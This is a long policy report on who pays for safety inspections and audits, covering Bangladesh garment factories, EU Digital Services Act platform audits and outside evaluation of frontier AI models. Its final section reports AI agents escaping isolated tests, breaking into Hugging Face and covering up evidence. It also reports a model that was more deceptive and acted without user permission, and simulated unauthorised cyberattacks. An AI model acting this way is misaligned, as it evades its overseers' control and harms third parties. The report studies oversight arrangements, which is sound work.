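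Expelling factories can also raise the repair rate. The Alliance dropped 178 factories for lack of progress, while 428 finished their repairs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). Suppose 100 factories have ten faults each. If 80 factories repair nine faults and 20 repair two, the overall rate is 76%. If the programme then drops those 20 from its figures, the rate rises to 90% without any further repairs.

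### Larger factories with richer customers

The three programmes also dealt with different factories. By the Accord's own figures, its factories averaged about 1,600 workers in 2026, whereas Paton's figures for the whole export industry in 2021 work out to about 1,000 per factory. A large factory may have more to repair, but it can spread the cost over more orders and probably borrow more easily.

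NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* reports that better-financed factories with Western customers were improving, while thousands of others couldn't afford repairs or had nobody overseeing them. A low repair rate in the government programme might therefore reflect factories' lack of money rather than weak inspectors. The buyers' groups could stop dealing with a dangerous factory, but it might stay open and sell to somebody else.

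Some of the worst remaining hazards may be in buildings the Accord does not cover. A fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, Dhaka, killed at least 16 people. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* page attributes the deaths to locked exits. As far as the organisation knew, its programme covered neither building.

### The owners' objections

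Factory owners complained about the cost of repairs and about the people who imposed it. NYU Stern put that cost at $250,000 to $350,000 per factory and listed a lack of funding among the reasons for delay. The work was also slow because owners lacked motivation and because genuine fire doors and sprinkler parts were hard to find.

Some factories did get generous help. In a testimonial in the International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh*, one says it received a grant for 75% of the cost of a fire detection and protection system and an interest-free loan from its buyer for the rest. Such help was probably unusual, since programmes tend to publish favourable testimonials and a shortage of money delayed many repairs. Brands could also undermine their promise by pushing down the prices they paid factories, which Anner (2018) calls the "sourcing squeeze" in *Binding Power*.

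Owners also thought outsiders were demanding too much. Paton reports that Miran Ali, a vice president of the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), was glad to see the end of "foreigners coming and prescribing what Bangladeshis have to do". When the Accord planned to add boilers to its inspections in 2019, the association's president, Rubana Huq, said the industry should monitor itself instead.

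This objection has some merit because the inspectors didn't pay for the repairs and the brands could leave much of the bill to the factories, so neither had a strong reason to keep costs down. But the inspectors had to follow recognised international or national standards, and they published their reports, so owners could publicly challenge unreasonable demands. Without neutral re-inspections, it is hard to know whether the inspectors asked for too much overall. The early evidence supports them at least on boilers. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster* (2025) reports that about a sixth of the boilers inspected by April 2024 had immediate safety problems.

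### Owners join the board

Factory owners eventually gained a say in the inspections. After a court case and pressure from the government, the Accord agreed in 2019 to hand over its work in Bangladesh. The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over in June 2020. Factory owners, brands and labour groups each hold a third of its 18 board seats, so the parties that pay for many of the repairs help govern the body that requires them.

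In 2021 the brands and unions signed the International Accord, a new agreement that kept the brands legally liable. BGMEA objected that nobody had consulted factory owners, according to *BGMEA says it wasn’t part of talks on new Bangladesh safety pact* (2021). *Bangladesh garment exporters’ lobby calls new worker safety accord ‘null and void’* (2021) reports that BGMEA then declared that any clauses contrary to Bangladeshi law were void and that the council answered only to its own stakeholders.

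Clean Clothes Campaign and two other labour groups argue that the owners' influence has weakened enforcement. The council now gives extra time to factories that seem cooperative or have fixed 90% of their original faults, even if the remaining 10% includes a missing fire alarm system. It expelled 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 5 in the first ten months of 2024.

The campaigners quote the minutes of a 2023 board meeting, which record that it is "much easier for the factories to get de-escalated now", although fewer expulsions could also mean that the factories had become safer. Of the 57 factories the council had expelled by October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and at least 13 of those supplied brands that had signed the Accord. Some brands were therefore also breaking the rules, or at least failing to notice which factories made their clothes.

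Boiler inspections were also slow. By December 2024, the council had not completed them at 1,211 of the 1,476 factories it covered. The next month, a boiler exploded at HDF Apparels, a covered factory, and injured at least 30 workers. The council had not reported inspecting it.

The campaigners have a long-standing interest in the Accord and want to remove factory owners from the day-to-day governance of its successor, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC). They blame the council's board rather than its senior staff. Brands had already helped delay the boiler programme before the Accord handed over to the council. In Textile Focus' *BGMEA’s observations on the concerns of Accord Witness Signatories about RSC’s Functionality*, BGMEA, the garment manufacturers' association, defends the arrangement as giving each group an equal voice. The campaigners' evidence is mostly about which hazards the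 council inspects and how firmly it enforces repairs, so it doesn't show that inspectors have started leaving expensive repairs out of their reports.

A recent dispute over workers' complaints shows how much power the owners have over the council's scope. In November 2025 the council was about to start handling complaints about matters beyond health and safety, such as wages. BGMEA told its members not to respond to the council's requests about these complaints, according to The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025). RMG Sustainability Council's *Minutes of BOD Meeting* (2026) records that the council's board then decided the expansion needed a phased plan and the board's final approval. The expansion was on hold in February 2026.

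At the end of September 2026, the safety programme still covered 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, and inspectors had made 297,126 findings since it began, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Average repair progress was 81%. The Accord changed its method of calculation in January 2026, so this figure doesn't show that progress has fallen since 2018. But hundreds of factories still had unrepaired hazards in April, when the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate extending the current agreement beyond 31 December 2026.

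## Audits of large online platforms in the European Union

Large online platforms in the European Union each choose their own auditor and pay for both the audit and any fixes, whereas the brands in Bangladesh shared one chief inspector. The platforms must also publish the auditor's recommendations and their own responses, so outsiders can check how a platform responded to a particular recommendation.

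The Digital Services Act is an EU law on how online services handle matters such as illegal content, advertising and children's safety. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### What Article 37 requires

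Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires an independent audit at least once a year:

1. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act and any official codes of conduct it has signed.
2. The auditor gives an opinion, which is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.
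3. Within a month of receiving the recommendations, the platform adopts an implementation report that sets out what it will do. If it refuses a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures it has taken.

This response duty resembles the ones on American agencies, but it falls on private companies.

The Act also sets rules to keep the auditor independent. The firm can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result.

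Under these safeguards, an audit firm can still sell the platform unrelated consultancy or audit its accounts, and Tech Policy Press notes that many of the first auditors had existing relationships with the platforms. The fee can't depend on the audit's result, but the platform can still consider that result when it chooses next year's auditor. Auditors in Gujarat filed false readings even under a stricter rotation rule than the EU's.

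### Who sets the pass mark

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the audits must be done. Platforms must not influence the auditor's tests or conclusions through contract terms or incentives. They must give the auditor access to data, staff and computer systems, and the auditor must attach the contract to the report. These provisions give the platform little control over the audit.

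The auditor must base the audit criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives an example from the audit of Facebook by EY, one of the Big Four accounting firms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold was seven infringements in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours.

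If a platform meets a benchmark it wrote itself but the auditor thinks the benchmark is too lenient, the auditor's conclusion under the regulation should be "positive with comments". The platform can therefore pass despite the auditor's objection. Superfund polluters had similar influence over their own standards, because they could write the risk assessments behind their cleanup goals.

Holznagel argues that the benchmarks should only provide ways of measuring compliance, because Article 37 requires auditors to assess compliance with the Act, not with the platform's reading of it. EY took a narrower view of its job. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and in its report EY left Meta to define ambiguous terms.

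### Results from 2024 to 2026

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors. The table converts the report's percentages for 2024 into numbers of services.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments overall | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
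| Positive overall | 0 | 1 (Stripchat) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook, Instagram) |
| Negative conclusions on individual duties | 11% | 6% |
| Positive with comments on individual duties | 17% | 15% |
| Positive conclusions on individual duties | 72% | 79% |

*From regulation to reality*, an earlier article by KPMG staff (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, 2024), counted 18 negative reports in 2024, apparently because it included the two that KPMG later classified as having no overall opinion.

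The overall opinions make the auditors look stricter than they were. Under the delegated regulation, one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. If a platform had 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it would have a 95% chance of failing at least one. A platform can receive a negative opinion for a minor fault, for which the auditor may have recommended only small changes.

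The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% is also hard to interpret. Platforms may have improved, but the three shares add up to 100%, so they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Auditors often withheld conclusions where the Commission was investigating, and platforms may be especially likely to fall short on those duties.

Companies had not published all the 2026 reports by 1 December (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*), so there is no full count for the third round.

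### What the auditors asked for

In 2025, auditors most often failed platforms on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they reported and how they can challenge the decision. KPMG found that 43% of conclusions on this duty were negative. Auditors told platforms to automate the notices, write formal policies and monitor the process better. They also recommended automatic detection of suspected crimes, and told several services, mainly adult sites and marketplaces, to improve their age checks. One platform received a negative conclusion for infinite scrolling and time-limited offers, both features of the product itself.

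Auditors were less critical of how platforms met their broadest duties. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, for example to elections or public health. Of the conclusions on reducing these risks, 9% were negative and 43% were positive with comments, while 17% of audits reached no conclusion. In their comments, auditors mainly asked platforms to document their reasons and timetables and to link each measure to a control the platform could monitor.

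Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that most recommendations on these two articles were "vague and procedural". For example, platforms must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact, and the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. None of the three named a feature that the platform should have assessed but hadn't, which would have required the auditor to decide what counts as a critical impact.

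### X and its first auditor

FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, in 2024, when the Commission was already investigating X's risk management. Unlike the other auditors in that round, FTI gave negative conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. One problem was X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which the company leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a way to reduce risk, but FTI expected X to assess whether leaving the posts up also created risk.

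X refused to implement FTI's recommendations on risk management. Albert reports that X's published response gave three reasons: the Commission's investigation was still open, the meaning of the duties was uncertain, and the Commission might disagree with FTI. None of these reasons concerns cost, and a written assessment is cheap compared with changing how X selects posts. But if the assessment found that the policy caused harm, the Commission might use it to demand expensive changes, so X may have had a financial reason to refuse even a cheap recommendation.

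X then replaced FTI with BDO, an accounting firm. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating, and BDO followed this advice. An auditor who reaches no conclusion on a duty doesn't have to recommend anything, so X had nothing to accept or refuse on those points in 2025, whereas in 2024 the response duty had at least required it to publish its refusal.

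X (2025) answered the rest of BDO's audit item by item. BDO's conclusion on the duty to deal with out-of-court dispute bodies was "positive with comments", but it recommended no measures. BDO accepted that X had a process, and no case had arisen during the audit period to test it. X therefore wrote "not applicable" under planned measures and timing.

Albert sees the switch as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. No one has shown that X chose BDO for that reason, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors. AliExpress was the only other platform from the first round to switch, and its first auditor, KPMG, had already withheld conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. Still, Article 37 lets platforms appoint their own auditors, so X was free to choose BDO, and it could predict how BDO would handle the investigation.

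### Pornhub and age checks

FTI also audits Pornhub, where the disputed remedy is checking the age of every visitor. This would be costly, since it would presumably drive many visitors away. FTI found in the 2025 round that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across the site, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI rejected this reasoning and found Pornhub non-compliant for the second year in a row.

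FTI knew after the first round that Pornhub objected to the remedy, but it did not soften its conclusion. Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after a negative finding. This is only one case, but it shows that an auditor can stand by its conclusion even when the client hires it and would pay for the fix.

### Why the auditors preferred process

Auditors made many recommendations about documentation, possibly because writing a policy is usually cheaper than redesigning a service. But they did ask for product changes where the duty was fairly specific, and mainly for documentation where it was vague. KPMG attributes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to how broad and subjective those duties are. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found a similar problem with a narrower duty, the disclosure of influencers' advertising. Auditors concluded that all eight platforms it compared met this duty, although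 the auditors interpreted it differently and tested it with varying rigour.

A better test of the cost explanation would compare equally clear duties, some cheap to meet and some expensive. Article 38 comes fairly close, because it requires large platforms to offer at least one way of selecting content that doesn't rely on profiling the user. According to Holznagel, campaigners had complained that this setting didn't stay on in Facebook and Instagram, but EY did not mention the problem. Making it stay on might reduce Meta's advertising revenue. However, EY hadn't set out what Article 38 required and reported little hands-on testing, so it may have missed the problem rather than omitted it to save its client money.

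Limited access is a weaker explanation. The law entitles auditors to the relevant data, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. There were exceptions, such as a risk assessment that X said existed but failed to give FTI. More often, auditors limited what they would judge, and an auditor who doesn't judge an algorithm is unlikely to recommend changing it. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn.

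Auditors may also worry about their own liability. Albert suggests that they withhold conclusions during investigations partly because the Commission might later contradict them. Fear of being sued may lead auditors to recommend nothing, whereas it led English surveyors to recommend too much work on blocks of flats.

The published reports could help researchers separate these explanations. Google (2025) lists the measures it will take in response to EY's recommendations and explains why it won't implement some of them. Google (2025) also published EY's audit of Google Play, which marks duties where Google has since corrected a failure. Researchers could classify every recommendation by likely cost, then check which ones platforms refuse and whether auditors repeat the expensive ones the following year. They would still miss anything an auditor dropped before the final report. They also couldn't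 isolate the effect of paying for the fix, because every platform pays for both the fix and the audit.

### What the Commission found

Large platforms pay the Commission a yearly fee towards the cost of supervising them, but they can't choose or dismiss it as they can an auditor. The Commission has named more faults in the products themselves than the auditors did. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the Commission's preliminary findings that Temu, an online marketplace, required safety test reports for very few products and often didn't check the ones it received. According to those findings, Temu also closed individual shops without stopping their owners from selling through others. Fixing these faults would require more inspections and staff as well as better records.

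The Commission has also accused Meta of underestimating the risk of scam advertisements. It wants Meta to verify advertisers and automatically detect fake accounts, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. Meta rejects the findings, which are preliminary.

| Service | What the auditor concluded | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|
| Stripchat | Fully positive in 2025 | Preliminary breach over access by minors, 2026 |
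| Pornhub | Non-compliant on protecting minors in 2025 and 2026 | Preliminary breach over access by minors, 2026 |
| Facebook, Instagram | No conclusion on most risk duties in 2024 | Preliminary breach over scam advertisements, 2026 |
| AliExpress | No conclusion on most risk duties in 2024 | €550 million fine over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
| Temu | No audit published by December 2025 | €200 million fine over its risk assessment, 2026 |

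Stripchat was the only platform with a fully positive audit in 2025, yet the Commission issued preliminary findings against it and three other pornography sites a few months later. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission preliminarily found Pornhub in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) dates the Pornhub finding to 26 March. According to SCL's *European Commission preliminarily finds Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos in breach*, the Commission considers it insufficient for visitors to just declare that they are adults. The Commission published its guidelines on this only in July 2025, so Stripchat's auditor may have applied an earlier, less definite standard.

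The comparison makes the difference between auditors and the Commission look somewhat larger than it is. Auditors have to cover every duty each year, while the Commission can spend years on a few suspected breaches. The Commission also has the authority to say what the law requires, which auditors were reluctant to do. A fairer test would compare an auditor appointed by the Commission with one chosen by the platform, with both given the same duties, evidence and time.

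The Commission is collecting evidence for an evaluation of the Act, which it aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026). National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and that the additional duties will apply from January 2027. OpenAI will therefore have to choose and pay an auditor for ChatGPT under Article 37.

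## Outside evaluation of frontier AI models

The Article 37 audit will cover ChatGPT as an online service. Outside evaluators already examine the models behind such services, concentrating on frontier models, the most capable ones available. They look for dangers such as help with biological weapons or AI agents that escape human control. The AI developer normally pays for any fix and decides what outsiders may see, but some evaluators refuse its money.

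### From test results to advice

Much outside evaluation produces findings without recommendations. METR, a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents, estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 42 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. OpenAI would have learned from a worse result that it had a problem, but not which remedy to choose.

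Evaluators also test safeguards by trying to get past them. This work leads more directly to advice, because a weakness they find usually needs a repair. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

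In a methodology review, evaluators check whether the developer's own tests measure what they are supposed to. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these reviews may lead to specific recommendations for better tests. The reviewers work within the developer's approach instead of proposing a new one, so their advice is mostly about how to measure a danger and only indirectly about how to reduce it.

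*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside assessment as voluntary and mainly about models' capabilities, with only a few AI developers taking part. An evaluator that reports a danger and leaves the remedy to the company doesn't have to guess what the company will accept. But the public then has no independent recommendation to compare with what the company did.

### What a mitigation costs

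A mitigation is a measure that makes a model less dangerous, such as extra training, a filter or a restriction on who can use it. It can cost the AI developer in several ways:

- Computing: retraining a model uses expensive chips, and so does running a second model to monitor the first.
- Staff time: engineers and researchers have to build the safeguard, test it and deal with its alerts.
- Delay: on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got onto the internet when it was supposed to be offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.
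- Slower or less useful service: a filter may have to check an answer before the user sees it, and an agent that asks permission more often finishes less work on its own. Mint reports that OpenAI faced a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it within its authorised limits.
- Refusals: a filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks some legitimate ones.

Even an accurate filter can refuse many legitimate requests. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others would stop 900 dangerous requests and refuse about 100,000 legitimate ones. That might be justified if the dangerous requests could help someone build a biological weapon, but not if they would only produce mild rudeness. Either way, an evaluator who recommends the filter knows that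 the company will lose some business.

Safety fixes also burden users who wait longer or can't get help with legitimate work as a result. And when an AI developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, some of the safety work passes to businesses that build on it. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI says these businesses can train its open models further to resist manipulation, and should filter the models' reasoning before showing it to users. If OpenAI ran a model as a service, it would have to do this work itself.

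### Who pays the evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, traced the evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe a model's tests and risks. Developers had done 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, leaving about 166 from outside, or roughly two per card. The same few evaluators appeared in different companies' cards, and some received money from companies they helped evaluate.

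A small group of charitable, corporate and government sources provided much of the funding, which was more concentrated than chance would explain. This concentration need not bias the results, but an evaluator that loses one of these funders may have few others to turn to. The study could map only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed some.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by subsidising their use of its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that some decline and that payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind also pays its outside testers for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute, but doesn't name them.

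Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. Apollo, which tests models for deception, generally asks clients for a market-rate fee. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. These rules address crude conflicts of interest, but a client that dislikes Apollo's findings can still hire a different evaluator next time.

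METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It relies on donors, including foundations and UK AISI, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026, so it can evidently survive without fees. But AI companies do give it access to models and a significant number of free tokens (the units of text by which they charge for use). If a company withdrew access to an unreleased model, no donor could restore it.

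| Evaluator | Money from the AI developer | Other help from the AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Model access and free tokens |
| Apollo Research | Usually a market-rate fee | Model access; no other grants or investments |
| Google DeepMind's outside testers | Payment for their time | Model access and higher usage limits |
| UK AISI and CAISI | No fee listed by the Future of Life Institute | Model access before release |

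UK AISI and CAISI can draw on public money, which makes them less dependent on any one company's fees. They still need a developer's cooperation to test its model before release. Anthropic, for example, gave UK AISI an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators have proposed minimum conditions on access, pay and conflicts of interest, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that those who pay for evaluations shouldn't control them.

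### Permission to publish

An assessor that refuses a fee can still face limits on what it publishes. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released, any work an assessor produces using an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and the assessor needs written approval before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The restriction is looser once a model is public. The Future of Life Institute reports that evaluators can then test the released version of an OpenAI model independently and publish without approval. Anthropic's evaluators can publish after the company reviews and possibly redacts their work. Google DeepMind's own staff write the reports on its outside tests.

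Outside assessors can avoid a company's veto by testing the released version of a model, but by then the company has already decided to release it. Such testing also doesn't help much with advice about internal systems, such as the software that monitors a company's own agents, because outsiders can't examine those without permission.

METR (2025) says that during one review, OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of a paper, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. METR agreed and says that its conclusions didn't change. But the deleted reference was the kind of evidence that can show what a company or an assessor cut from a draft.

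### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

That paper described tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, including for harmful purposes. Before the release, OpenAI therefore trained its own versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested whether they reached the level that its safety policy calls "High". It concluded that they didn't.

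OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers read a draft of the paper, received unpublished details and questioned its authors for an hour. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and said it had acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

METR published its own count for the 17 recommendations it had made:

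| Subject of METR's recommendation | Made | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model's best performance in tests | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **8** |

OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of METR's recommendations. The two organisations must also have counted or graded some recommendations differently. METR made 17, 6 of them highly urgent, and subtracting these from OpenAI's totals would leave the other reviewers with 6 highly urgent recommendations but only 5 recommendations overall.

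The advice changed the tests. OpenAI added training data that more closely matched a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and created a similar test whose answers the model couldn't have seen in training. It also stated its assumptions about attackers' resources and separated questions that a model refused to answer from those it couldn't answer. OpenAI paid for these changes, even though some could have made the model look more dangerous.

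OpenAI published its reasons for declining three highly urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted it to let the model make several attempts and keep the best one in all the tests. OpenAI had done this for some tests and expected little from repeating the rest.
- A reviewer advised it to stop using ProtocolQA, the laboratory troubleshooting test, when deciding whether a model was "High", because the test covered real-world risks imperfectly. OpenAI said that removing it would leave a major gap.
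- It declined to compare how open and closed models refuse requests, because it thought the comparison would reveal little.

OpenAI's refusal to drop the ProtocolQA test shows that the cost of carrying out a recommendation can be misleading. Dropping a test costs almost nothing. But METR noted that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert benchmark on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Without ProtocolQA, a future model might have reached "High" sooner, and OpenAI would have had to provide stronger safeguards. OpenAI's reason for keeping the test may still be right, since o3 also fell short of experts on the new troubleshooting test, and a test that covers a risk imperfectly can be better than none.

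METR also asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI answered that it made a holistic judgement. It later said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but didn't tell METR what they were. METR therefore classed this recommendation as only partly addressed.

### A budget of 14 working days

OpenAI limited the scope of the advice before the reviewers gave any. A recommendation was in scope only if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or add new ones, and could be carried out in 14 working days with obtainable data. The time limit corresponds to a budget cap in the illustrative model at the start of this report. A two-month laboratory study would have been out of scope even if a reviewer thought it was worth the delay.

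A company can reasonably set a deadline for advice it wants to use before a release, but OpenAI also chose the release date. A reviewer who accepts that date as fixed can't really ask whether better evidence would justify waiting. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights at all.

An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines invited advice on mitigations, but the final version did not. METR still suggested one mitigation, which it considered low priority, and OpenAI didn't adopt it. METR doesn't say why OpenAI narrowed the scope. One possible reason is cost, and another is that few mitigations work reliably on a model that strangers can retrain.

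The review is good evidence that an AI developer will pay to improve its tests when outsiders advise it to. It provides little evidence on whether evaluators avoid recommending expensive mitigations, because OpenAI had told them that mitigations were outside the review's scope. As at the Superfund sites, control of the study may have shaped the advice more than sympathy for the payer did.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

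OpenAI drew a similar line in 2026. In July, its agents escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on an inquiry by two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

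Greenblatt (2026) says that the investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' raw reasoning. Their agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's plans for fixing the problem. According to METR's opening statement, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI made no undisclosed redactions of information important to the conclusions.

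OpenAI says in its technical report that it engaged other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings and help identify changes that would reduce future risk. So the evaluators who refused payment studied the agents, while advisers who were presumably paid by OpenAI helped with the fixes. One innocent explanation is that CrowdStrike knows more about securing computer networks. But this division of work meant that METR couldn't say in its report whether OpenAI's planned fixes were good enough.

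Greenblatt called OpenAI's openness an excellent precedent, but Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation terrifying in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

In late July, before the inquiry's report, METR separately called on AI developers to log incidents like this one and investigate the worst of them thoroughly. It wanted independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which an AI developer may regard as among its most valuable secrets. On 6 October METR advised companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security, because agents had begun covering up evidence.

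OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. In its August report, it promised stronger monitoring of models in development, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside evaluators more access. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new weaknesses. This monitoring is one of the safeguards that had been off limits to outsiders in August.

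It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to METR. OpenAI had its own reasons to improve monitoring after such an embarrassing incident, and no rule required it to answer each of METR's recommendations. METR publicly asked in July for much more than it got in August. An evaluator softening its advice to suit OpenAI would be unlikely to do that, although asking every company for better access may be easier than telling one company to delay a product.

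### A shelved model

In September 2026, after bad results from its own staff, OpenAI also made a large sacrifice by dropping its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

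OpenAI employed the assessors, controlled the tests and bore the cost of delaying the model past October. Its decision to delay shows that this arrangement does not always lead to convenient findings. Internal staff can report a serious problem, and the company will sometimes act on it.

This case is limited evidence for two reasons. The Hugging Face incident had made a bad release unusually dangerous for OpenAI's reputation, so the company may have expected to lose more by releasing the model than by waiting. The public is also more likely to hear about a model that a company withholds for safety reasons than about a warning that the company overrules.

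The UK AISI, an outside evaluator, had found a related problem in the previous model. Mint reports that in the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. The finding was about the model's behaviour, and Jain attributed the decision on GPT-6.1 to OpenAI's own tests. The institute's result may have made OpenAI more alert to such behaviour, but nothing in these accounts connects it to the decision.

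### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, a few days after the news about GPT-6.1. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes its statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also told The Wall Street Journal the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

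Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He says the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

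Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. In a joint letter, the three dismissed employees said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

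The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't described the alleged breach in detail, which may protect confidential information but also makes its account impossible to check. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found.

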